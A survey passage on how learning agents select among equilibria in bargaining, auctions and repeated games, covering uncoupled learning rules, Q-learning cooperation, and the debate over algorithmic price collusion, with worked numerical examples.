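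If the buyer allows for asks as low as 0, the two regrets are equal at x = (2/3)v_B. If the seller follows the same principle, they trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least ½, and with uniform valuations they capture half of the first-best gain. If the buyer instead considers only asks that sellers actually make, and the lowest of these is ¼, the regrets are equal when v_B − x = (x − ¼)/2. This condition gives the buyer's offer in the linear equilibrium of Chatterjee and Samuelson. The offers in that equilibrium therefore satisfy the criterion without any beliefs about valuations, and they capture 84 per cent of the first-best gain when valuations are uniform.

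A single price satisfies the criterion too. Suppose everyone who can gain at a price of 0.9 bids or asks that price, while all other sellers ask 1 and all other buyers bid 0. No agent ever has regret, so regret learners who reach this pattern will stay there. With uniform valuations, however, they capture only 27 per cent of the first-best gain. They could also stay in the no-trade equilibrium.

### Unusual valuations in place of mistakes

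Agents with private valuations may depart from a convention without making a mistake. A buyer who refuses the usual price may value the item less than most buyers. In *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents*, Myatt and Wallace (2002) build a learning model in which all departures come from such differences. Players always choose a best reply, but payoffs vary from player to player around a common average.

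The model covers coordination games with two actions. Only the losses from leaving a convention alone affect a player's choice, so the earlier stag hunt is equivalent to a game in which matching on hare is worth 3, matching on stag is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth nothing. In each period a randomly chosen player leaves, and a newcomer takes its place. For the newcomer, the values of the two matches are normally distributed around 3 and 1, with standard deviations σξ_H and σξ_S. If a share x of the remaining players hunt hare and the two values vary independently, the newcomer chooses hare with probability

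Φ( [3x − (1 − x)] / (σ√(x²ξ_H² + (1 − x)²ξ_S²)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Myatt and Wallace show that the population spends most of its time near stable Bayesian equilibria of this game, even if the variation in payoffs is not small. For example, with σ = 0.5 and both ξs equal to 1, one equilibrium has about 4 per cent of players hunting hare and the rest hunting stag. The hare hunters have unusual payoffs that make hare their best choice.

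As σ goes to zero, departures become rare and a single convention prevails. Which convention prevails depends on how many departures it takes to leave each one, as in adaptive play, and also on how likely each departure is. The effect of likelihood is clearest with two players, where a single departure is enough to start a switch in either direction. With all standard deviations equal to 1, hare is much harder to leave than stag, because a newcomer who meets a hare hunter prefers stag 0.13 per cent of the time, while one who meets a stag hunter prefers hare 16 per cent of the time.

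Now suppose the value of hare varies four times as much between players. A newcomer who meets a hare hunter then prefers stag 23 per cent of the time, so hare becomes the easier convention to leave. In the limit, the two-player game selects stag, the efficient convention, whenever ξ_H is more than three times ξ_S. Bergin and Lipman showed that unequal mistake rates can reverse selection. Private valuations give one reason for the rates to differ, because agents leave a convention more often when they disagree more about its value.

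Lowering the exploration rate therefore may not prevent moves between conventions when bargaining agents' valuations are redrawn. If valuations vary enough, some agents will depart from any convention because it does not suit them. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, valuations take only a few values and each type's equilibrium action is its only best reply, so departures from a convention require mistakes.

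### Paying to learn the partner's type

Few works build directly on this approach. One citation index lists seven that cite Jensen and colleagues, including the book version of the same paper. Another of the seven, *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition* (Rozzi, 2021), lets agents pay to find out their partner's type. Two groups prefer to coordinate on different actions, as if each had its own language, and agents who fail to coordinate get nothing. Agents who pay can choose one action with their own group and another with outsiders.

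A higher cost of learning a partner's type can increase waste. For example, suppose half of the agents prefer language A and half prefer B, and that an agent earns 3 by coordinating on its preferred language, 1 by coordinating on the other, and nothing if coordination fails. In one arrangement, agents who prefer A always use it, and agents who prefer B use A with them and B among themselves. Only those who prefer B need to know their partner's type. They earn 2 on average if they know it and 1.5 if they always use B, so they will pay up to 0.5 to find out. If the cost is higher, they do better by always using B, and every meeting between the two groups fails, which is half of all meetings.

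## Learning rules designed to reach efficient outcomes

Designers of bargaining agents can choose how the agents explore. Bergin and Lipman showed that if mistake rates vary between states, they can favour almost any outcome. Several learning rules use this by making agents explore less when they are satisfied, so that they leave poor outcomes sooner than good ones. Agents can follow these rules without knowing what their partners want, so the rules suit agents with fixed private goals.

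### Uncoupled learning

A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's behaviour does not depend on the other agents' payoffs. Adaptive play is uncoupled because each agent responds only to its own payoffs and a record of its partner's actions. A completely uncoupled rule uses only the agent's own actions and the payoffs they earned. Pradelski notes that agents could follow such a rule without knowing that they are in a game.

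In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no deterministic learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent adjusts gradually, in a direction that depends only on everyone's current behaviour and its own payoffs. Such rules can fail because an equilibrium depends on everyone's payoffs, while each agent knows only its own. A seller that is doing as well as it can against the buyer's current offers cannot tell whether the buyer could do better, and the two may adjust to each other forever.

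Random search avoids this problem because dissatisfied agents who try their actions at random eventually try every combination, including the equilibria, without having to work out where the equilibria are. But Yakov Babichenko showed in 2012 that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The rules below are therefore guaranteed only to keep agents at a good outcome most of the time.

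### Moods and benchmarks

*Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2012) describes a completely uncoupled rule that favours efficient equilibria. Each agent stores a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a "mood" that determines how it searches.

| Mood | Action in the next meeting | How the mood changes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The benchmark action, or with probability ε a random other action | If the payoff changes without an experiment of its own: hopeful after a rise, watchful after a fall |
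| Hopeful | The benchmark action | Payoff still above the benchmark: content, with the higher payoff as its new benchmark. Equal: content. Below: watchful |
| Watchful | The benchmark action | Payoff still below the benchmark: discontent. Equal: content. Above: hopeful |
| Discontent | A random action | Content once it accepts its latest action and payoff as benchmarks |

An agent in a hopeful or watchful mood waits for a second meeting before it reacts, so it does not respond to a single experiment by its partner.

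If a content agent's experiment raises its payoff by Δu, it adopts the new action with probability ε^G(Δu). A discontent agent that earns u settles on its current action with probability ε^F(u). F and G both decrease linearly, so agents are more likely to accept larger gains and higher payoffs. With n agents, G must lie between 0 and 1/2 and F between 0 and 1/(2n), which makes acceptance much more likely than an experiment when ε is small.

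The rule also requires the game to be interdependent. From any combination of actions, every group that leaves out at least one agent must be able to change the payoff of someone outside the group. With two agents, each must always be able to affect the other's payoff. One discontent agent can then make everyone else discontent, and the whole group searches again.

Nash's demand game never meets this condition. If one side's lowest possible demand is compatible with the other side's highest, an agent making that lowest demand gets it whatever its partner does. If the two are incompatible, an agent making that highest demand always gets nothing. The contract game, in which both sides must name the same contract, meets the condition.

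Pradelski and Young prove that if an interdependent game has a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, the stochastically stable outcomes are the pure equilibria with the highest total payoff. If there is no pure equilibrium, the agents favour combinations of actions that give a high total payoff and leave no agent much to gain by deviating. The slopes of F and G determine how much weight total payoff and the gain from deviating each receive.

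### An example with three contracts

Suppose a supplier and a customer play the contract game with the three contracts from the earlier example, here called A, B and C. Let F(u) = 0.24 − 0.003u for both agents.

| Contract | Supplier | Customer | Total | Resistance to leaving | Resistance to settling on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 | 65 | 2 | 0.285 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 32 | 2 | 0.384 |
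| C | 36 | 1 | 37 | 2 | 0.369 |

If both agents are content with contract C, they can reach contract A as follows:

1. The supplier experiments by naming A. The customer gets nothing and becomes watchful. The supplier also gets nothing, so it keeps C as its benchmark.
2. The supplier experiments again in the next meeting. The customer gets nothing a second time and becomes discontent.
3. The customer now names contracts at random. If it names A or B twice in a row, the supplier gets nothing twice and becomes discontent too.
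4. Both agents name contracts at random until they happen to name A together. The supplier accepts its payoff of 5 with probability ε^0.225 and the customer accepts 60 with probability ε^0.06, so both accept with probability ε^0.285.

Leaving any of the three contracts takes two experiments, so selection depends on how readily two discontent agents settle on each one. The resistance to settling is the sum of F over both agents, which is lowest where their total payoff is highest. A tree rooted at A has a resistance of 2 + 2 + 0.285 = 4.285, compared with 4.384 for B and 4.369 for C. States in which the agents are content with different contracts add the same amount to every tree. When experiments are rare, learning therefore favours A. Adaptive play with uniform mistakes favours B, which has the lowest total payoff.

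### Efficient outcomes that are not equilibria

*Achieving pareto optimality through distributed learning* (Marden, Pao and Young, 2014) presents a simpler rule that maximises the total payoff whether or not the outcome is an equilibrium. Agents are either content or discontent, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A content agent repeats its action except with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of agents. A discontent agent acts at random. A content agent remains content if its action and payoff stay the same. In all other cases, an agent that earns u becomes content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

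Suppose two agents can each make an honest claim or an exaggerated one. They earn 0.8 each if both are honest and 0.3 each if both exaggerate. If only one exaggerates, it earns 0.9 and the other earns 0.1. An agent earns more by exaggerating whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to exaggerate, and Pradelski and Young's rule selects it. Under the rule of Marden and colleagues, honesty is the stochastically stable outcome, because two discontent agents who both try honesty settle on it with probability ε^0.4, while two who both try exaggerating settle on that with probability ε^1.4.

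Honesty can last because an exploited agent changes its behaviour. With ε = 0.01, if one agent experiments with exaggeration, its partner's payoff drops to 0.1 and the partner becomes discontent about 98 per cent of the time. The partner then acts at random, which usually makes the exaggerating agent discontent as well.

### Agents that test their beliefs

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, give each agent an explicit belief about how often its partner takes each action. The agent chooses its actions by applying the softmax formula to the payoffs it expects under this belief. The agents keep their policies fixed for an epoch of many rounds. Each may then test statistically whether its belief fits what its partner did.

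If the belief fails the test, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent still explores by drawing a new one with probability ξ^f(value), where ξ is between 0 and 1, the value is the payoff the agent expects, and f is a positive, increasing function. The agent therefore explores less often when it expects a higher payoff.

As ξ goes to zero, the agents spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria, because beliefs that don't fit soon fail a test. Among these equilibria, they favour those in which the agents' lowest f(value) is as high as possible. The agent with the lowest f(value) is the most likely to explore, and one exploration is enough to upset an equilibrium if the new belief leads to behaviour that contradicts everyone else's beliefs. The resistance to leaving an equilibrium is therefore the lowest f(value) in it. A tree's total resistance excludes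 the resistance to leaving its root, so the tree with the least total resistance is rooted at the equilibrium that is hardest to leave.

If all agents use the same f, this rule favours the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off agent. In the stag hunt from the earlier sections, the lowest payoff is 4 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare, so the agents favour stag. Adaptive play favours hare. In the three-contract example, the agents favour B, where the worse-off agent gets 12, although A has about twice the total payoff. Whether a rule leads to a good outcome depends on whether the designer cares about the total or about the worse-off agent.

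This approach also applies to the demand game with demands of 3, 5 and 7. With f(u) = u + 1 and ξ = 0.1, an agent at the even split explores after about one in a million passed tests. At 7–3, the agent that gets 3 explores after about one in 10,000, so the even split lasts longer.

Wang and Wu extend the result to repeated games in which the situation changes over time and agents value future payoffs. Agents no longer need to see each other's actions, as long as what they observe lets them tell any two partner policies apart. In the three-demand game, an agent's own payoffs are enough, because demanding 7 shows how often the partner demands 3, and demanding 5 shows how often the partner demands 3 or 5.

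### When efficiency means collusion

An outcome that benefits the learning agents can harm everyone else. Wang and Wu apply their rule to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms with no costs sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. In the single-round equilibrium, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each firm earns 16. If each produces 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. The firms together gain 4, but the buyers' surplus falls from 32 to 18.

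In a single round, either firm could raise its profit from 18 to 20 by producing 4 units instead of 3. When the game is repeated, the firms can sustain 3 units each, because both can respond to a deviation by producing 4 units each for some rounds. Each such round costs the deviating firm 2 in profit, so two rounds are enough to deter a sufficiently patient firm. Producing 4 units each in every round is also an equilibrium, but the learning rule favours 3 units each because it favours a high minimum profit.

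Wang and Wu prove that if firms are patient, remember enough past rounds and observe one another's output accurately, a designer can set the learning parameters so that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. An outcome is collusive here if the lowest profit of any firm exceeds the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. No firm has to aim for the highest joint profit for this to happen. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest that equal production allows. A longer memory never lowers the minimum profit that firms expect in the selected outcome, because they can always ignore the oldest round.

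### Games with several stages

Many negotiations take several rounds of offers, and an early offer affects what the agents can earn later. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier rules to games with a fixed number of stages. One part of the algorithm, the critic, estimates what each combination of actions will earn from the current stage to the end. The other part, the actor, applies an existing selection rule to these estimates separately for every stage and situation, as if they were the payoffs of a one-stage game.

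The rule the actor uses determines the properties of the long-run outcome. With the rule of Marden and colleagues, the agents maximise their total payoff over all stages. With Pradelski and Young's rule, they reach the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, provided that a pure equilibrium exists. Both rules require the game to be interdependent at every stage and in every situation.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a two-stage stag hunt in which two hunters earn 3.75 each if they both choose stag in each stage and 1 each if they both choose hare. They ran each version 100 times for 10,000 steps. The hunters came to choose hare with log-linear learning and stag with the rule of Marden and colleagues.

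The extension is less private than the original rules because agents must observe one another's actions. They also need an estimate for every combination of actions. If two agents each have 11 possible offers, negotiate over ten stages and consider only the last pair of offers, each needs about 146,000 estimates.

### Private payoff scales and the choice of a learning rule

These rules compare payoffs between agents, although each agent's payoff scale is private and may be arbitrary. Suppose the supplier's designer doubles all the supplier's payoffs in the three-contract example. The supplier's preferences stay the same, but the totals for A, B and C become 70, 44 and 73. Pradelski and Young's rule then favours C, the supplier's best contract, instead of A, its worst. Making the supplier's F twice as steep has the same effect. But if one agent always experiments twice as often as the other,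 the selected outcome does not change.

Under Yang and Wu's rule, the supplier benefits from a smaller scale instead. If its designer divides its payoffs by 20, they become 0.25, 0.6 and 1.8 under the three contracts. The smaller of the two agents' payoffs is now largest under C, where the customer gets 1, so the agents favour C rather than B.

An agent can also gain by changing how readily it explores. Yang and Wu illustrate this with two players who want to meet but prefer different events. The first gets 2 at the opera and 1 at the football, and the second gets 1 at the opera and 2 at the football. If both use f(u) = u, both meeting places are stochastically stable. If the second player uses f(u) = u − 0.1 instead, its f at the opera falls from 1 to 0.9. This makes the opera easier to leave, and only the football remains stochastically stable.

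The same method works in bargaining. In the demand game with f(u) = u + 1, suppose the buyer switches to f(u) = (u + 1)/2. Its f(value) at the even split falls from 6 to 3. When the buyer gets 7 and the seller gets 3, both have an f(value) of 4, so the agents favour this split instead. The seller can restore the even split by making the same change. Each agent therefore does better by halving its f, whatever the other does. Once both have done so, the even split is less stable because each agent explores more often. With ξ = 0.1, each explores after one passed test in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

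An agent can also be designed not to learn. If the supplier always names contract C, a customer that follows Pradelski and Young's rule will eventually settle for C and a payoff of 1, because naming any other contract gives it nothing. The supplier then earns 36, instead of the 5 it would earn if it also followed the rule. The guarantee in *Achieving pareto optimality through distributed learning* likewise assumes that all agents follow the algorithm. A company that runs both agents can ensure this, but two companies that each build their own agent have a reason to depart from the algorithm.

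### Redrawn valuations

The guarantees do not hold for agents whose valuations change from meeting to meeting. In the earlier two-price equilibrium, a seller that values the item at 0 earns 5 from the high buyer and 3 from the low one. Suppose this seller follows Pradelski and Young's rule with a benchmark payoff of 5. If it meets the low buyer twice in a row, which happens a quarter of the time, it becomes discontent and abandons a good strategy even though nobody has deviated.

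*Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the selection of welfare-maximising outcomes to payoffs that vary at random. An agent could treat its changing valuation as such a disturbance, but it would then learn a single offer for all its valuations. In the example with a seller at 0 or 6 and a buyer at 4 or 10, the best pair of fixed offers leads to trade at every meeting, even when the seller values the item more than the buyer. The average gain is 4, compared with 4.5 in the two-price equilibrium.

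In the models of Wang and Wu and of Zhang and colleagues, behaviour can depend on a changing state that every agent observes. This state could include private valuations only if the agents revealed them to each other.

Alternatively, agents could treat a complete bidding rule, with an offer for every type, as a single action, and its average payoff over many meetings as that action's payoff. They would then play a game with fixed payoffs. If that game is interdependent, Marden and colleagues' learning rule would favour the bidding rules with the highest total gain. These could include honest bidding, which achieves the first-best. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to equilibria, and honest bidding is not an equilibrium in the double auction.

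There are two practical obstacles. Agents under this rule react to any change in payoff, but the average payoffs they measure fluctuate. Each agent also has about 26 billion possible bidding rules when there are ten types and 11 possible offers. Even if the agents overcame both obstacles, each could still gain by shading its offers, so they would stay honest only as long as both kept to the learning rule.

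### Speed of convergence

In theory, the favoured outcome prevails as the exploration rate ε approaches zero, but this can require impractically low rates. Pradelski gives an example of a game with two equilibria, one paying each agent 40 and the other paying each 50. The first is risk-dominant, but Pradelski and Young's rule favours the second. Their total resistances are 4.52 and 4.50 respectively, so the ratio of time spent at the worse equilibrium to time spent at the better one shrinks only as ε^0.02. This factor is still 0.87 at ε = 0.001, and it doesn't fall to 0.01 until ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

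A steeper F would strengthen the selection, but the limits on F keep the difference in resistance between any two pure equilibria below one half. Even with a difference of one half, the factor reaches one hundredth only at ε = 0.0001, and leaving an equilibrium then takes on the order of 100 million meetings.

The rule of Marden and colleagues can discriminate more sharply between outcomes. In the example with honest and exaggerated claims, the corresponding factor is ε, so it is already one hundredth at ε = 0.01. Each of the two agents then experiments about once in 10,000 meetings. But experiments become much rarer as the number of agents grows. With ten agents and the same ε, each experiments at most once in 10²⁰ meetings.

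Belief tests are slow because they must almost never give a wrong result. In the three-demand game with ξ = 0.1, Yang and Wu's formula requires about 73,500 meetings per test if the agents must detect beliefs whose error exceeds the permitted level by 0.05. At 7–3, the agent that gets 3 explores after one in 10,000 passed tests, so leaving this split takes more than 700 million meetings on average. Wang and Wu say that their method requires agents to know how the game works and to coordinate their epochs, and that it scales poorly as the number of situations grows.

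Some of this slowness is unavoidable in large games. Pradelski cites proofs that uncoupled rules can take exponentially long to reach a Nash equilibrium, or even an efficient outcome that gives every agent at least what it could secure alone. He leaves open whether his rule would work well at moderate exploration rates, where agents move between outcomes much faster. Young has shown that selection can be strong even when mistakes are not rare, but the result covers only two-action games in large populations whose members err independently.

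## Q-learning agents that never stop exploring

Theorists designed most of the learning rules discussed so far to prove results about them. Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, is a standard machine learning tool with fewer guarantees. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) notes that a single Q-learning agent provably finds the best policy in a stable environment, but that there is no such general result for games between several learners. The equilibrium these learners reach and how long they stay there depend on details that adaptive play leaves out.

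### The update rule

A Q-learning agent keeps one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. After it takes an action, it receives a payoff r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and changes that one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)].

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, determines how much the agent values later payoffs.

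In adaptive play, an agent draws a fresh sample each round, whereas a Q-learner's estimates change gradually. Suppose two agents play the demand game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, care only about the current round (γ = 0) and have settled on a split that gives the seller 7 and the buyer 3. The seller's estimates are 7 for demanding 7 and 5 for demanding 5. If the buyer demands 5 by mistake, the seller gets nothing, and at α = 0.1 its estimate for 7 falls to 6.3. Four mistakes in a row reduce it to 4.6, and the seller switches to demanding 5. At α = 0.01, the switch would take 34 consecutive mistakes. A low learning rate therefore acts like a large sample. The timing of mistakes also matters, because the estimate recovers between them.

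Exploration also changes the payoffs that the agents learn. If the buyer explores at rate ε = 0.1, demanding 7 earns the seller 6.5 on average and demanding 5 earns 4.8, so the gap narrows from 2 to 1.7. When γ is above zero, the agent's own exploration matters too, because the update uses the value of the best action in the next round, which an agent that keeps exploring sometimes won't choose.

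### Slower updates and basins of attraction

Martucci and colleagues replace this maximum with an average over what the agent will actually do, exploration included. In their algorithm, Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA, each agent keeps two tables of estimates:

1. For a batch of many rounds, the agent follows an epsilon-greedy policy from its acting table, which it leaves unchanged.
2. During the batch, it uses its payoffs to update a valuation table, which estimates what each action earns against the partner's current policy.
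3. After the batch, it usually moves its acting values part of the way toward the valuation table. The policy learning rate is the fraction of the distance they move. With a fixed probability, called inertia, it skips this step.
4. It copies the acting table into the valuation table and starts a new batch.

The algorithm modifies one by Arslan and Yüksel from *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015), in which agents switch to the newly learned best reply at once. Its convergence proof requires a low exploration rate. Martucci and colleagues prove convergence for any exploration rate ε between 0 and 1, as long as the game is weakly acyclic. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any combination of policies, some series of switches to best replies, by one agent at a time, leads to an equilibrium. If the batches are long enough, the agents reach an epsilon-greedy Nash equilibrium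 with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

Long batches average out the partner's exploration, so agents rarely leave an equilibrium once they reach it. Selection therefore depends on where the agents start rather than on how many mistakes it takes to leave. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the share of starting points from which the agents reach it.

Martucci and colleagues study these basins in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The previous section's game with honest and exaggerated claims is an example. Each agent gets 0.8 if both are honest and 0.3 if both exaggerate. If only one exaggerates, it gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. Each agent remembers only whether both were honest in the last round. In one possible equilibrium, both always exaggerate. In the other, both follow a version of Grim Trigger, in which they are honest if both were honest in the last round and exaggerate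 otherwise.

At ε = 0.05, the formulas in the paper give three regimes for this game:

- If γ is below 0.18, the agents are too impatient for Grim Trigger, and always exaggerating is the only equilibrium.
- If γ is between 0.18 and 0.99, both equilibria exist.
- If γ is above 0.99, always exaggerating is again the only equilibrium. A very patient agent would respond to Grim Trigger by staying honest even after an exaggeration, in case its partner explores honesty. But the best reply to an agent that is always honest is to exaggerate.

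The paper's introduction describes the third regime as one of unique cooperation, which contradicts its own proposition.

Where both equilibria exist, agents that switch to best replies at once reach Grim Trigger from a quarter of starting points. Slower updates change this share. Suppose one agent always exaggerates and the other follows Grim Trigger. Each would do better by adopting the other's policy, so whichever switches first determines the equilibrium. Both outcomes are equally likely when agents switch at once, but with slow updates the agent with more to gain tends to switch first, because its values move toward a more distant target and change sign sooner. In the game of claims at ε = 0.05, the formula for very slow updates gives this pair a 12 per cent chance of reaching Grim Trigger at γ = 0.25, 71 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 98 per cent at γ = 0.95.

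Slow updating therefore enlarges the basin of whichever equilibrium the differences in Q-values favour, whether or not it is cooperative. The basin of Grim Trigger can cover as little as 1/16 or as much as 3/4 of all starting points. Martucci and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of parameters. In one case, slow updating enlarged the basin by close to 150 per cent from the baseline of one quarter. The theory predicted outcomes from the mixed start well for policy learning rates below one half, and inertia had little effect when the rate was close to 0 or 1. The simulations used exact Q-values instead of estimates from finite batches, so they don't show how sampling noise would change the basins.

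### Cooperation under constant exploration

A larger basin for Grim Trigger barely improves efficiency if the agents keep exploring. At ε = 0.05, two agents that follow Grim Trigger stay honest for about 20 rounds, until one of them exaggerates by mistake. They then exaggerate for about 1,600 rounds on average, until both explore honesty in the same round.

Another policy, win-stay, lose-shift, recovers much faster. An agent that follows it is honest if both agents made the same kind of claim in the last round, and exaggerates if their claims differed. After a single mistake, both exaggerate once and then return to honesty. The next table compares the three policies in the game of claims at ε = 0.05.

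| Policy of both agents | Rounds in which both are honest | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always exaggerate | 0.06% | 0.31 |
| Grim Trigger | 1.25% | 0.32 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 90% | 0.76 |

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study agents that remember both actions from the last round, which makes win-stay, lose-shift possible. The agents use the standard Q-learning update with constant learning and exploration rates. They never settle permanently on one policy, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time the agents spend on each.

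Their prediction is based on the idea that agents leave an equilibrium when noise reverses the order of two Q-values, which is most likely in the situation where the two values are closest. If we ignore exploration, the smallest gap in the game of claims is proportional to 0.5γ − 0.1 under win-stay, lose-shift and to 0.2 when both agents always exaggerate. The gaps are equal at γ = 0.6, so cooperation should dominate above that value. Exploration raises the threshold to 0.68 at ε = 0.05 and 0.77 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2 the threshold exceeds 1, so cooperation should not dominate however patient the agents are.

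Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of parameters, with ten starting points each and 200 million rounds per run. On their scale, a perfect prediction scores 1 and a constant guess at most 0.5. The prediction scored about 0.95 on whether the agents both defect most of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 on whether they both cooperate most of the time. In between, the agents often take turns exploiting each other. The main tests cover only learning and exploration rates from 0.1 to 0.2 and discount factors up to 0.85. At lower rates or with more patient agents, the starting point can still affect the results after 200 million rounds.

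*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also reports that exploration can destroy cooperation. At ε = 0.2, none of its 100 runs produced cooperation, because win-stay, lose-shift was no longer stable. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) finds in simulations that Q-learners cooperate under stricter conditions than stochastic stability implies.

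Noise can also help cooperation. When agents learn from finite batches, their estimates vary by chance even if no agent changes its policy. According to Martucci and colleagues, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found that this sampling noise roughly doubles the frequency of cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with learning from exact averages.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves it. In a stag hunt that began with mutual defection, smaller batches led to cooperation sooner. But the share of time agents spend at each equilibrium depends on how easily they leave each one. When exploration is rare, they spend more time cooperating if cooperation is risk-dominant. In the earlier stag hunt, hare is risk-dominant, so with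 smaller batches agents would switch more often but still spend more time hunting hare in the long run.

### Changing the temperature of softmax learners

More exploration can eliminate an equilibrium for softmax agents. In the stag hunt at temperature 0.5, the earlier mistake rate of 12 per cent assumes a partner that always hunts stag. If both hunters err that often, stag earns 3.5 instead of 4, so they choose hare more often. This lowers the payoff from stag again, and the process repeats until they hunt hare almost all the time.

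In a stable outcome, each agent's softmax choice probabilities must be consistent with the payoffs that result from them. Economists call such an outcome a quantal response equilibrium. Martucci and colleagues cite results by Leslie and Collins (2005) and by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) that softmax Q-learners converge to such equilibria in important classes of games.

If the two hunters choose stag with the same probability x, it must satisfy

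x = 1 / (1 + exp((3 − 4x)/τ)).

At temperature 0.2, there is one solution in which both hunters hunt stag about 99 per cent of the time and another in which both almost always hunt hare. The stag solution disappears at a temperature of about 0.28, so if a designer raises the temperature from 0.2 to 0.3 for long enough and then lowers it again, hunters who started with stag will end up hunting hare. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, the same change would move hunters from hare to stag. In this game, a temporary increase in exploration can thus move agents to the risk-dominant equilibrium, where they stay.

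More exploration can also make learning converge when it otherwise would not. In a two-state version of matching pennies, *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) finds that learning is chaotic without exploration and converges to a mixed-strategy equilibrium with it.

### The dispute over pricing algorithms

Economists have studied equilibrium selection by Q-learners most closely in pricing, where cooperation between sellers harms customers. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), Q-learning firms that remembered past prices learned to punish competitors for undercutting them, and kept prices above the competitive level. According to Martucci and colleagues, Den Boer and colleagues (2026) object that this collusion takes implausibly long to develop.

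How exploration changes over time matters for both questions. Calvano and colleagues let exploration decline until the firms almost stopped experimenting. Xavier Lambin and others argue that this decline can itself produce high prices, and that apparent punishments may be an artefact of the learning process.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study firms that cannot remember past prices and so cannot deliberately punish anyone. If these firms stop exploring, they can keep charging any common price forever. But if they keep exploring uniformly at a constant, very low rate, the competitive price is the only stochastically stable outcome. A single experiment can move the firms out of any collusive state, and a series of such moves leads to a competitive state that takes at least two simultaneous experiments to leave.

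Reaching the competitive price can take so long that it rarely happens in simulations, because exploring an unprofitable price can raise its estimated value. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the firm's usual price has an estimate of 10. The firm tries a price with an estimate of 5 and earns nothing. The update still counts 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the profits the firm expects after returning to its usual price, so at α = 0.15 the estimate rises from 5 to 5.6. When competition later drives the firm to this price, profits fall short of the inflated estimate, and both firms may go back to higher prices. The waiting time grows faster than exponentially as γ rises. The firms reach the competitive price much sooner if at least one of them explores only profitable prices or does not explore at all.

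Geng and colleagues find similar temporary cooperation in a game where each agent can give up c so that its partner gains b. If the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), memoryless agents with sufficiently optimistic initial estimates can keep cooperating, although defecting always yields a higher payoff. With b = 4 and c = 1, this occurs at any ε below one half. Their result describes how the estimates move on average, whereas Xu and Zhao analyse the random process itself, in which rare events eventually end the collusion.

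Softmax exploration could also change the long-run outcome. Xu and Zhao explain that under softmax, the resistance to a mistake is the gap between Q-values, so collusion is hard to leave once the Q-values for competitive prices have fallen far enough. They cite a 2024 result by Dolgopolov that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be stochastically stable under softmax.

The evidence therefore does not support the claim that Q-learners generally collude or that they generally compete. Memoryless agents with rare, uniform exploration eventually compete, but may first collude for longer than any practical run. Agents with memory can spend most of their time cooperating even with constant exploration, if they are patient enough and explore little enough.

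### Sealed bids with private valuations

A Q-learner whose valuation is redrawn can treat that valuation as the situation s and learn a separate offer for each type. With ten types and 11 possible offers, it needs 110 estimates, instead of one for each of the 26 billion complete bidding rules.

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) tests this approach in first-price and second-price auctions. Two epsilon-greedy bidders received independent valuations from the same uniform distribution and observed only their own valuation and payoff. In both formats they converged to the Bayesian equilibrium, in which the bidder with the higher valuation wins. Their average payoffs stayed slightly below the equilibrium level only because they always explored at least 5 per cent of the time.

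This success may not carry over to a double auction, which has many equilibria, some of them very wasteful. Several related experiments leave out part of the problem:

- *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) includes an experiment in which all Q-learning bidders have the same constant valuation. Over 1,024 observations, the number of bidders and the discount factor had the largest effects on revenue, while the auction format had no significant effect on its own.
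- *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) uses epsilon-greedy bidders as a baseline in a double auction for electricity. Each learns the average payoff of every possible price, but agents who find no partner can trade with the grid.
- In *Double Auctions with Two-sided Bandit Feedback* (2022), buyers and sellers do not know their own valuations at first and learn them by trading.

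None of these designs matches the opening example, in which one buyer and one seller each know their own valuation and lose the whole gain if they fail to agree.

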